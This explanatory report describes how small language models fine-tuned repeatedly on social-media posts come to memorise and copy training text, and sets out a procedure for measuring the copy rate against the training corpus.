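# Memorisation and verbatim copying in small language models fine-tuned for many epochs on social-media text

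## Training a small language model on one community's posts

A language model has memorised a piece of its training text when it gives that text a high enough probability to reproduce it. The result can be verbatim copying, where the generated text matches a training string exactly, or near-verbatim copying, where it differs by a few words. People who adapt a small pretrained model to one online community or account often encounter this problem, because they often have only a few thousand to a few million short posts and train on them repeatedly. With more passes, a larger share of the model's output is text that somebody already posted. Most controlled research on this effect uses other kinds of text. The evidence for tweets and Reddit posts is thinner, and much of it comes from hobbyists' write-ups.

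### What the model computes and what fine-tuning changes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with lower probabilities for other words. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. Programs can use different rules for drawing the token, called decoding methods, and the choice affects how much copying appears.

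The probability of a post is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If every token in a twenty-token post has a probability of 0.5, the model will produce that post about once in a million attempts. If each probability is 0.99, the model will produce it about four times in five.

Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of web text through the network in batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't have the voice of any particular community. Chat assistants are then trained further on instructions and human preferences. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind many early Reddit bots,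 is a base model without this further training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, specialised corpus. Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest version as continuing training as if the new data came at the end of the pretraining data. This procedure does not separate a community's style from its sentences, which matters for copying. The updates that make a subreddit's slang more probable also make the exact next word of each post more probable.

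### Small models and the people who train them

*Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025), a review, notes that "small language model" has no accepted definition, and counts the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as small compared with the 405-billion-parameter version. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion parameters because larger models typically need high-end graphics processors. For work on social-media posts, the useful range is from about 0.1 billion parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to about 8 billion.

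Cost and replication are both reasons to stay in that range. To replicate a finding that rests on a language model, researchers must reproduce what the model did, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) argues that they can do so more reliably with a small open model they run themselves. They also keep control over where the data is stored.

Much of the early work was done for fun. The open-source framework *ssi bot* provides scripts for fine-tuning GPT-2 and code for a Reddit bot that takes in comments and posts the model's replies. The best-documented project of this kind is r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a subreddit where fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 write all the posts and comments. It succeeded r/SubredditSimulator, which used Markov chains, a much simpler method that picks each word based on the few words before it.

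The creator of r/SubSimulatorGPT2 collected up to about 500,000 comments from each subreddit, and the titles and text of its submissions, and put them in one file per subreddit, usually 80 to 120 megabytes. Markers in the file showed where each item began and ended, whether it was a submission, a top-level comment or a reply, and which item it answered. The creator then fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 345M (listed elsewhere as 355M) for each subreddit, usually for about 20,000 steps. To start a thread, a program gave one subreddit's model only the marker for a new submission, and the model wrote the rest. The models for other subreddits could then reply, each prompted with the submission and the marker for a comment. The project grew to 130 subreddits. In January 2020 a single 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on all the subreddits replaced the separate models.

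Researchers train such models to study a community's views without surveying its members. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B separately on six datasets, four from Reddit and two from religious forums. They gave each model 266 prompts about social groups, collected 13,300 answers from it, and scored the answers for sentiment and toxicity. They used the answers as synthetic data about what each community thinks.

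Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, simulated whole social networks using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They grouped real users into 25 types and trained a separate add-on for each type with LoRA, which leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Across 595 simulations, they found that training on posts made the text harder for an automatic classifier to identify as machine-written. In a comparison on one of the models, it also made the simulated users change their opinions more often.

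### Loss, steps and epochs

Training programs track progress with the loss. For a single token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and the program averages it over many tokens. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01. Training loss is the average over the posts in the training corpus, and validation loss is the average over posts the trainer kept out of it.

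Early in fine-tuning, training loss and validation loss both fall, because the held-out posts share the format and vocabulary of the rest. If training goes on long enough, the model overfits, and validation loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists the usual remedy, early stopping, which means ending the run when validation loss starts to rise. Overfitting is measured by average loss, but memorisation concerns individual strings, so the model can assign very high probabilities to a few posts while the average shows no sign of a problem.

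Training loss alone does not show when a model starts to memorise its training text. Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2019) published a popular guide to fine-tuning GPT-2 with the package gpt-2-simple, which reports the average training loss as it runs. According to the guide, when this average stops falling, the model has converged and more training may not help. This is a weak signal on a small corpus, where the loss can keep falling for a long time because the model is memorising the posts.

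A training step is one update of the parameters, computed from one batch of text. An epoch is one complete pass over the corpus. In Google's example, a dataset of 1,000 items with a batch size of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch. Language-model scripts often cut the whole corpus into long sequences that ignore the boundaries between posts, so the conversion has to count tokens:

epochs = steps × batch size × sequence length ÷ tokens in the corpus

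Hobbyists usually report training length in steps, and the same number of steps can amount to very different numbers of epochs. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so an r/SubSimulatorGPT2 file of 80 to 120 megabytes holds about 20 to 30 million tokens. GPT-2 processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so 20,000 steps at one full sequence per step cover about 20 million tokens, or 0.7 to 1 epoch. The creator of r/SubSimulatorGPT2 followed Gwern's tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, which used two sequences per step on a smaller GPT-2. That setting would double the number of epochs. The best-known subreddit models therefore probably went over their corpora only once or twice.

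The guide by minimaxir uses a smaller corpus, a 1.3-megabyte file of 16,000 of the top-scoring titles from the subreddit r/AskReddit. Including the markers around each title, the file has perhaps 400,000 tokens. At one sequence per step, the package's default of 1,000 steps would make about two and a half epochs. The 20,000 steps that gave a large subreddit about one pass would give this file about fifty.

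The guide reports that some of the generated titles were very close to real ones, attributes this to overfitting on short text, and recommends less training, more data and a check that the output is unique. This evidence is informal, because the guide doesn't count the close titles or define "very close". r/AskReddit titles are also formulaic enough that two people will sometimes write nearly the same one.

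The formula needs some care in use:

- **Accumulated batches.** Some scripts add up the corrections from several small batches before making one update. The batch size in the formula then has to include all of them. If a script accumulated five sequences per step, the r/AskReddit run would come to about thirteen epochs, not two and a half.
- **Padding.** Wald and Pfahler made each pair of a post and a comment a separate example of at most 128 tokens. When a script pads short examples with filler to reach a fixed length, counting tokens overstates the epochs, and the simpler calculation of steps × batch size ÷ number of examples is the right one.
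- **Random sampling.** Many scripts draw sequences from random places in the file. After one nominal epoch, chance alone leaves over a third of the text unused, while other passages have come up two or three times.

How closely a model fits its training text depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as well as the number of epochs. When Gwern trained the smallest GPT-2 on 117 megabytes of poetry, the loss did not fall below 2.5 overnight at the script's default rate. After large cuts to the rate, it fell to about 1.95.

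Wald and Pfahler stopped at two epochs, with 1.4 to 2.8 million examples per community. In trial runs, models trained for longer tended to produce text that had little to do with the prompt and kept returning to the dataset's niche themes. This is a sign of overfitting on real social-media data, but they gave no measurements, and it is unclear whether the off-topic text was copied or merely limited to the same themes.

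### Three things called repetition

People who complain that a fine-tuned model "repeats itself" may mean any of three faults, and each calls for its own test.

An output is copied if it matches text in the training corpus. Detecting copying requires searching the corpus, because a copied post looks like any other good post. The copy rate is the share of outputs that match, and it depends on how strict the matching rule is.

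Looping is repetition within a single output. In an example from Gwern's tutorial, a model trained for about 116,000 steps began a passable poem about the sea, then produced dozens of lines such as "With a love that never will" and "With a sorrow never still", over and over. The average training loss at that point was about 2.3, so the model was still giving the correct next token a probability of only about one in ten. A model with that loss is far from reciting its corpus in general, so looping is a poor sign of memorisation. Looping and copying also need different remedies. Wald and Pfahler used a setting that prevents any run of three tokens from occurring twice in the same output. This stops most loops, but it would not block a copied post unless the post repeated itself.

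A model can produce the same output twice without copying any post, because a program that always takes the most probable next token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. It can also do so because it has memorised a post and keeps reproducing it. Comparing the outputs with one another cannot distinguish these cases, so searching the corpus is still necessary.

### Why copying matters

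Wald and Pfahler removed usernames and other personal information before training, but an ordinary search for a sentence reproduced word for word can still lead to its author. One of their datasets contains every post and comment from r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit has since banned. Two others come from a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. A model that copied from these sources would republish posts written for a particular audience, in some cases after the originals were no longer on the site.

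Copying also makes old posts look new. When a parody bot copies a joke, readers credit the bot instead of the person who wrote it.

The damage to research is harder to spot. Wald and Pfahler use a model instead of simply scoring the posts because, they argue, it can pick up associations beyond the individual sentences that mention a group. If the model is copying its training posts, that advantage disappears, and its answers become a sample of those posts drawn with unknown weights.

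Tests of realism do not detect this copying, and may even give it a better score. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human threads from simulated ones, and treated lower accuracy as a sign of greater realism. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.99% to 95.3% after the model had trained on real posts. The examples of human writing came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning posts, so a simulated user that recited one of those posts would look human to the classifier, and the copying would count as greater realism.

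## How repeated passes turn a post into a stored string

At every training step the program computes the gradient of the loss on the current batch. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, so the program moves the parameters a small distance the other way. In the simplest form of training, that distance is the learning rate η times the gradient. A step on post B then changes the loss on post A by roughly

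change in loss on A ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If A and B are the same post, every term is a square, so the loss on the post falls. If they are different posts, the effect can go either way. Posts that share slang or a format usually have gradients that agree, and training on one improves the model's predictions on the other. Posts that open alike and then continue differently pull against each other, because raising the probability of one continuation lowers the other's.

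In each epoch, one training step directly raises a post's probability, and the other steps train the model on other posts. The probability jumps at that step, falls part of the way back during the others, and jumps again in the next epoch from a slightly higher level.

### The rise and fall between repeats

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, recorded this pattern step by step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, and swapped passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training batches. They inserted each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The log probability of its key phrases jumped after every insertion, then fell until the next one. Each jump took several steps because training used momentum, which spreads each gradient over later updates.

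An older experiment shows the same thing over whole epochs. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, worked with canaries, which are invented strings that researchers plant in training data so that they know exactly how often each one occurs. A typical canary was "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. To measure how well a network had stored it, they ranked it by probability among all the strings of the same format:

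score = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among a billion possibilities scores about 30, and a canary that was never in the training data typically scores about 1. The researchers call this score "exposure", but this report uses "canary score" because "exposure" has a different meaning below.

One experiment placed a single canary near the start of a small sample of financial news, with shuffling turned off so that the canary appeared at the same point in every epoch. The score spiked after the batch containing the canary, then drifted down over the rest of the epoch. It was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three, which cut the number of guesses needed to find the digits by a factor of more than 100. The model was a small recurrent network trained from scratch, so the shape of the curve is a better guide to how GPT-2 would behave than the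 speed at which the score rose.

The decline continues after the repeats stop. In *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built for studying memorisation, scores on passages that occurred 256 times rose while the copies were still appearing in training, peaked after the last one, and then decayed. A fine-tuning run over a few thousand posts ends before that long decline, because every post returns in every epoch and so was last trained on at most one epoch before the end.

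### Why copies appear suddenly

Over repeated passes, the log probability of a post rises fairly smoothly, but the rate of verbatim copying does not. A post's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small gain on every token becomes a very large gain on the whole post.

In an invented example, a model gives the tokens of a 30-token post an average probability of 0.5 after the first epoch, 0.9 a few epochs later, and 0.99 late in the run. This average is the geometric mean, which corresponds to the average loss. The chance that the model produces the whole post is the average raised to the 30th power. The table also includes a shorter and a longer post.

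| Average token probability | 10-token post | 30-token post | 60-token post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion |
| 0.9 | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 55% |

A sample of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly contain no copy of the 30-token post at an average per-token probability of 0.7, about one copy at 0.8, and about 42 at 0.9. The parameters did not change abruptly between those checks.

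Short posts can be reproduced verbatim after fewer passes because the probability of generating a whole post is the product of its token probabilities, and a short post has fewer tokens. For an even chance of being generated in full, a 10-token title needs an average probability of about 0.93 per token, a 30-token post 0.98, and a 60-token post nearly 0.99. Many tweets and most Reddit titles are near the short end of this range.

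One improbable token can make an exact copy of a post unlikely, even when the average token probability is high. If 29 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one rare name has 0.01, the model reproduces the post less than 1% of the time. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that models memorise nouns, proper nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives, so names and numbers may hold copying back less than this example suggests. They attribute this to such words acting as a label for the individual text. When they put a unique number in front of every training example, the model memorised the examples faster.

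The table also assumes that the opening is enough to identify this post. If a program gives the model only the marker for a new post, the probabilities of all possible posts must add up to 1. A model that had perfectly stored 10,000 equally likely posts would then produce any particular one about once in 10,000 outputs, even though every output would be a copy. Carlini and colleagues found a small example of this. Their nine-digit canary ranked first among all possible numbers, but it began with 2 and the network's most likely first digit was 0, so choosing the most likely digit at every step would have missed it.

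A model can reproduce fragments of a string before it can reproduce the whole string, which gives some warning of full memorisation. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs of up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 samples, and tracks a partial-match score in the epoch before each sample becomes fully memorised.

### Counting exposures

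An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a given post. For a whole run,

exposures = epochs × copies of the post in the corpus

A post that occurs once in the corpus gets ten exposures in ten epochs. A joke posted by five people gets ten in two epochs, so duplicate posts accumulate exposures much faster than the rest of the corpus.

The number of repetitions is only a first approximation, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed with fine-tuning canaries in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. In one task, a model learned to rewrite emails, and some target emails ended in a random four-digit code that was not in the input. With Qwen3-1.7B, codes that occurred eight times had a median memorisation score of about 4 out of a possible 13.3, and codes that occurred sixteen times reached the maximum.

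Timing changed these results a great deal. Eight occurrences in the first fifth of training gave a median of 3.26, and eight in the last fifth gave 6.80, as expected if later training on other text weakens memorisation of a string. The larger GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to classify banking queries, gave 3.68 for early occurrences and the maximum for late ones. When the learning rate shrank over the run, as it does in many fine-tuning scripts, the order reversed. Early occurrences scored 8.76 and late ones 1.32, presumably because the last steps were too small to store much. Under such a schedule, the final epochs probably add less copying than the exposure count implies.

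The other strings in the corpus also affect memorisation. On the banking task, canary codes that occurred four times had a median of 3.36 when every canary occurred four times, but reached the ceiling when the corpus also held codes with more repeats. This makes it hard to name a number of exposures that is safe for every corpus.

An exposure also causes little memorisation if the input already contains the answer. When the code was visible in the banking query, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 occurrences, because the model had only learned to copy from the input. Reddit replies that quote the comment above them probably work the same way, because the model can predict the quotation from the prompt and is less likely to store it.

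### Fitting a style and storing strings

Each training step on a post teaches the model both what the post shares with others and what is unique to it. Chang and colleagues repeatedly inserted a passage during training and, after each insertion, tested the model on an exact sentence from it, a paraphrase of that sentence, and questions that combined several sentences. The model improved most on the exact sentence, less on the paraphrase, and least on the combined questions. When they inserted a different paraphrase each time instead of the same passage, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost disappeared.

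Adding more posts from the same community is like adding paraphrases, since members keep making similar points in new words, whereas another epoch repeats the same text exactly. Once the model has learned most of what the posts share, further passes mostly improve its predictions of the details of individual posts.

A low loss on a training post can therefore mean either that the model has learned the community's language well enough to predict the post, or that it has stored the post. To separate the two, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, train a second model on everything except the string in question. They count the string as memorised from the epoch in which the first model's loss on it drops below the lowest loss the second model ever reaches on it. A model could reach a loss above that level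 by learning from the other strings.

Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and other models on artificial languages with known grammars, and found that the models memorised different strings at different epochs. By the epoch with the lowest test loss, when the model had learned the language best, it had memorised nearly every string of a varied language and a sizeable share of a more repetitive one. The researchers concluded that a model cannot learn a language as well as possible without memorising some of its training strings.

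The model would not necessarily reproduce those strings, because a string crosses the line whenever its loss is lower than the second model's, even if that loss is still high. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a fixed cut-off, a loss of 0.2. By the best epoch, nearly all strings in the repetitive language had reached it, but none in the varied language had. Even at a loss of 0.2, a 30-token post would have only about a 1-in-400 chance of being reproduced in full.

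### Memorisation before overfitting

Because validation loss is an average over unseen posts, it can still look healthy when memorisation is well under way.

Carlini and colleagues added a single sentence (a "canary") containing a social security number to five megabytes of news text and trained a network until validation loss was at its lowest. Given the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network filled in the rest. It had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, so a model can store an unusual sentence without having room for the entire corpus. On a smaller sample of the same text, test loss was lowest at epoch 10, when the canary score also peaked. Stopping there, as is recommended, would have produced a model that already ranked the canary first.

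Tirumala and colleagues extended the point to transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess, and took overfitting to begin in the first epoch in which validation loss rose. Larger models generally memorised a larger share of tokens before that epoch. Any fluent model guesses many common words correctly, and these count as memorised, so the share is weak evidence of how many whole passages the models could reproduce.

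The same caution applies to their work on forgetting. They trained a model once on a new batch of text, returned to the normal corpus, and tracked how often the model's top guess was correct on that batch. This share fell quickly, then levelled off at a floor that was higher in larger models. Some of the remaining correct guesses must be words the model would have guessed anyway. Training on the batch several times before returning to the corpus raised the floor by about one percentage point.

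For fine-tuning, the closest evidence comes from Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, news and emails. At first the model memorises while also improving on unseen text. Then, in a phase they call "memorization only", validation loss stays flat while memorisation keeps rising. Finally, validation loss gets worse. They measured memorisation by how reliably a test that compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-2 could tell training texts from unseen ones. A text can become detectable this way long before the model would write it out, so the risk grows during the "memorization only" phase even though the model may not yet copy anything.

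### Splitting each step into learning and forgetting

These experiments track the outcome of the tug-of-war between a string's own steps and everybody else's. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measure the two sides separately. Their method is an exact version of the formula at the start of this section. It averages the string's gradient along the path from the old parameters to the new ones, and it uses the updates of AdamW, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each gradient and shrinks all parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). Each influence on the string's loss then splits into three factors:

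influence = −(sensitivity of the string's loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the string's gradient. If it is positive, the update lowers the loss on the string. If it is near zero, the update barely changes that loss, and if it is negative, the update undoes some of the storage.

They applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints and training data, and concentrated on the version with one billion parameters. They counted a string as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always taking the most probable next token, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorised strings that occur more than five times in the training data ("recited"), 32 that occur five times or fewer ("recollected"), and two control groups of strings the model had not memorised. The two terms come from *Recite,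 Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which found that recited strings make up most of what Pythia memorises, but that the recollected share grows over training.

The memorised strings differed from the controls mainly in alignment. Alignment with the update from a string's own occurrence was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited strings, about 0.25 for recollected strings and about 0.18 for controls. Alignment with updates from the rest of the training data turned negative for recited strings at around step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, while for recollected strings it stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other text keeps overwriting the recited strings, mostly in the lowest layers of the network, so the model retains them only because they keep recurring in the training data. The recollected strings are stored in directions that the rest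 of training barely changes, so a few occurrences are enough to memorise them.

The model also learned individual tokens faster than whole strings, as the product rule predicts. By step 10,000 its top guess was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised strings, but it was less successful at producing all 32 tokens of a string in a row.

Two checks support the account. In a test on just 128 strings, a simple classifier that used only the loss at step 10,000 separated memorised strings from controls with 84.4% accuracy, and adding the new measurements raised this to 90.6%. The researchers also zeroed the parameters that had contributed most to memorisation, about two in every 100,000 parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The model could then no longer reproduce the strings, and its loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1.

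The researchers measured simulated training steps because Pythia's developers did not publish the internal state of the training algorithm. They took a saved checkpoint, built a batch containing the string, and computed one update without momentum. The cosines are best used to compare groups of strings.

### Does the account hold for fine-tuning?

The algebra carries over to fine-tuning, since it applies to any run that uses AdamW, but the numbers probably don't. In pretraining, a model sees a string again only if the corpus contains copies of it, and those may be far apart. In fine-tuning, it sees every post once per epoch, so by the sixth epoch a post that occurs once in the data has had as many exposures as a string the model recites after pretraining.

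The repeats are also much closer together. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the smallest Pythia model tested memorised only some of the planted passages when each appeared about once in 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. A run over 16,000 r/AskReddit titles repeats each title every 16,000 titles, but a title is only about 25 tokens long, so there is far less text between repeats to overwrite it.

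Fine-tuning also starts from a model that can already produce fluent text, whereas Pythia memorised much of its data while still learning basic grammar. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tested whether a single training step on a string could predict its memorisation during fine-tuning. They trained a base model for one step on a single sequence, recorded how far the loss on that sequence fell, and discarded the step. Then they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on a million sequences and checked which ones it had memorised. For code, mathematics, web pages and books, between 39% and 78% of the memorised sequences had shown an unusually large drop given their starting loss. For WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots and the closest of the six datasets to social media, only 25% to 28% had.

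Repetition within the corpus explained much of the rest. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised and unmemorised sequences with similar starting losses and drops in loss, and counted how often their eight-token phrases occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among WildChat sequences with a moderate drop, the median count was about 5,100 for those that Pythia-1.4B had memorised and 105 for those it had not. This fits findings from pretraining, where a string needs some training steps that favour it and enough repeats to withstand the steps that don't. But the runs lasted a single epoch, so the repeats came from phrases shared across the corpus, and the study did not measure how much of a post the model forgets between epochs.

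## Checking generated posts against the training corpus

The experiments described so far track strings that the researchers chose in advance. But someone running a bot has thousands of generated posts and doesn't know which of them another person wrote first. To find out, they have to search the training corpus for each one.

The number they want is the copy rate. Under the simplest matching rule, an output counts as a copy only if it equals a whole training post. The copy rate is then the total probability the model gives to all the distinct posts in the corpus:

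copy rate = P(post 1) + P(post 2) + … + P(last post)

Each P is the chance that one run of the generator, with a fixed prompt and decoding method, produces that post. The sum can be close to 1 even when every term is tiny. For example, the earlier model had stored 10,000 equally likely posts and produced any one of them only once in thousands of outputs. If such a model finishes 95% of the posts it starts, its copy rate is 95%.

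Comparing the outputs with one another would miss nearly all of this copying. Of 1,000 outputs from that model, about 950 would be copies, but they would come from about 906 different training posts, so only about 44 would repeat an earlier output.

Buz, Frost and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wit, Creativity, and Detectability of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 (355 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) for five epochs on 411,189 titles from r/Showerthoughts, a subreddit for witty one-sentence observations. They called the number of duplicates negligible, at 13 in 10,000 outputs for GPT-2 and 162 in 10,000 for GPT-Neo, but did not say what they counted as a duplicate. If they meant outputs that match a training title, the copy rates are 0.13% and 1.6%. If they meant outputs that match each other, the counts are weak evidence of how much the models copied. A model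 that output only training titles, each with equal probability, would produce only about 120 repeats in 10,000 outputs. GPT-2's 13 repeats would then be compatible with a copy rate of up to about a third, and GPT-Neo's 162 with any copy rate.

### The procedure

1. Fix the checkpoint, the prompt, the decoding method and the maximum length, and record them. Decoding settings alone can change the rate, so a rate without them means little.
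2. Generate n outputs, at least 1,000, and cut each one at the marker that ends a post.
3. Normalise the outputs and the corpus with the same code. Convert everything to lower case, reduce runs of spaces to one, replace every link and every username with a fixed placeholder, and delete emoji.
4. Index the corpus, with a hash set for whole posts and a suffix array for shorter spans.
5. Look up each output. Record whether the whole post matches and how long the longest matching span is.
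6. Divide the number of matching outputs by n, and report the result with a confidence interval.
7. Run steps 3, 5 and 6 on human posts that the trainer kept out of training.

Without normalisation (step 3), a change of capital letters or a new username hides a copy. The index also has to contain the version of the corpus the model trained on. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3 for three epochs on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six communities that discuss dieting and body image. They first removed links, mentions, hashtags and emoji, so a search of the raw tweets would miss many copies. Normalising too much creates false matches. Two posts that contain only a username and a link become identical once placeholders replace both, so posts with no words left are best discarded.

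Outputs that repeat the same symbols need separate treatment, because they can match the corpus without reproducing anything anybody wrote. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the outputs of three open models for training text. They dropped an output if a compression program shrank it to less than a tenth of its size and fewer than half its characters were letters. This removed at most 0.75% of outputs.

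A hash set is enough to find outputs that copy a whole post. It computes a storage position from the text, so checking an output against a million posts takes about as long as checking it against a thousand. Finding shorter copied spans takes a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list starts with "cat sat on the mat", and its last two entries are "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search.

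Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built indexes of this kind in *Infini-gram* for corpora that total 5 trillion tokens. An index takes seven bytes per token, and counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that rate, the index for a 30-million-token subreddit file would take about 210 megabytes and a search would need about 25 binary-search steps, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

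*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index to highlight the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. For each position in the answer, the program searches for all the text from there to the end. If the corpus does not contain that text, the search ends where it would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. In the example above, a search for "the cat ran" ends next to "the cat sat on the mat", so the longest match is "the cat". The program therefore needs only one search per position, and it can check an answer of about 450 tokens against 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in around 4.5 seconds.

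OLMoTrace then discards most of the spans it finds, keeping those whose tokens have the lowest product of corpus frequencies. The number it keeps is capped at 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which means two spans for a 30-token post. It also excludes spans that run across a full stop or a line break, so a copied two-sentence joke would be cut in half. Barmina and colleagues wrote SimpleTrace, an open-source version for large batches, and dropped this restriction in their experiments, which is the better choice for posts.

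### What counts as a match

The copy rate depends heavily on the matching rule. In an invented example, a training post reads "my cat has never paid rent and she still judges me for being late", and the model outputs "my dog has never paid rent and he still judges me for being late". Most readers would call this a copy, but a rule that requires the whole post to match exactly would not count it.

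| Rule | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Whole post | No match |
| Longest matching span | 6 words |
| Five-word sequences that also occur in the training post | 3 of 10 |
| Word edits needed to turn one into the other | 2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 |

The whole-post rule, which counts a generated post as copied only if it exactly matches an entire training post, is easy to explain and rarely wrong when it reports a long match. However, it misses a copy with even one changed word. It also misses copying when the generator runs past the end of a post and writes two copied posts in a row, or stops at the length limit halfway through one.

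The longest matching span avoids these problems, but it needs a minimum length because short spans match by chance. Barmina and colleagues tested everyday sentences that did not occur whole in the training data, and the longest span these sentences shared with the data averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens. Their corpora held between 7 billion and 6 trillion tokens. Chance matches should be shorter in a subreddit file of 20 million tokens, so a minimum of ten tokens is a reasonable start for posts. Studies of longer text usually set the minimum at 50 tokens, which would exclude most tweets.

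Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, count only matches of at least 50 characters and report the share of each output's characters that lie inside one. They observe that strings of this length include both rare memorised text and stock phrases. The share is useful for posts because it distinguishes a post copied throughout from one that borrows a phrase.

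Counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words, is the oldest approach. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced RAVEN, a set of analyses that count the generated n-grams found in neither the training set nor the preceding text. Each model was compared with human text from the same source that the model had not trained on. In the human text, 6% of word pairs were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the output of models trained on Wikipedia. For sequences of more than six words, a larger share of the models' text was new than of the human text, but GPT-2 several times reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. Average n-gram overlap can look normal even when a few outputs are complete copies, so it is better for tracking trends during training than for measuring how often a model copies.

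Near-verbatim rules tolerate a few changes. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in text A + words in text B)

The cat and dog posts share 12 words in order, and each has 14, so their ROUGE-L score is 24 ÷ 28, or 0.86. Chu and colleagues deleted every generated tweet that scored above 0.7 against any tweet from the community, and this rule would have caught the pair. But "good morning everyone" and "good morning to everyone" also score 0.86, though neither would count as copied, so a ROUGE-L threshold also needs a minimum length.

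A fixed tolerance in words has the same weakness. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which studies books, accepts a 50-token passage as a near-copy if at most five token edits would make it match the original. Five edits would rewrite half of a ten-token tweet. Barmina and colleagues scale their limits to the length of the output. Their program finds runs of shared words, joins runs separated by a small gap, drops the short ones, and reports the share of the output that remains. On the invented pair, it would join the runs across both changed words and count 12 of the 14 words.

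For social-media posts, the whole-post rule and a near-verbatim rule work well together, both with a minimum length of about ten tokens. The whole-post rule gives a firm lower bound on copying, and the difference between the two results shows how much copying involves small changes. A trainer should choose the rules and the minimum length before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a minimum length that makes a model look original.

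### How often unseen human posts match

Short posts such as "lol", "thank you", "this" and "happy birthday" occur many times in any large corpus, and a model that imitates the community well will write them as often as its members do. These matches are not evidence of memorisation. The held-out baseline measures how common they are in human posts that came from the same source but were not used for training.

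The held-out posts used for the baseline should come from the same community and the same months as the training posts, so the simplest method is to set aside a random sample before training. If the trainer then removes every sampled post that also occurs in the training corpus, the baseline will be zero and therefore useless. Post length also affects the comparison, because a model that writes shorter posts than the members do will match more often by chance.

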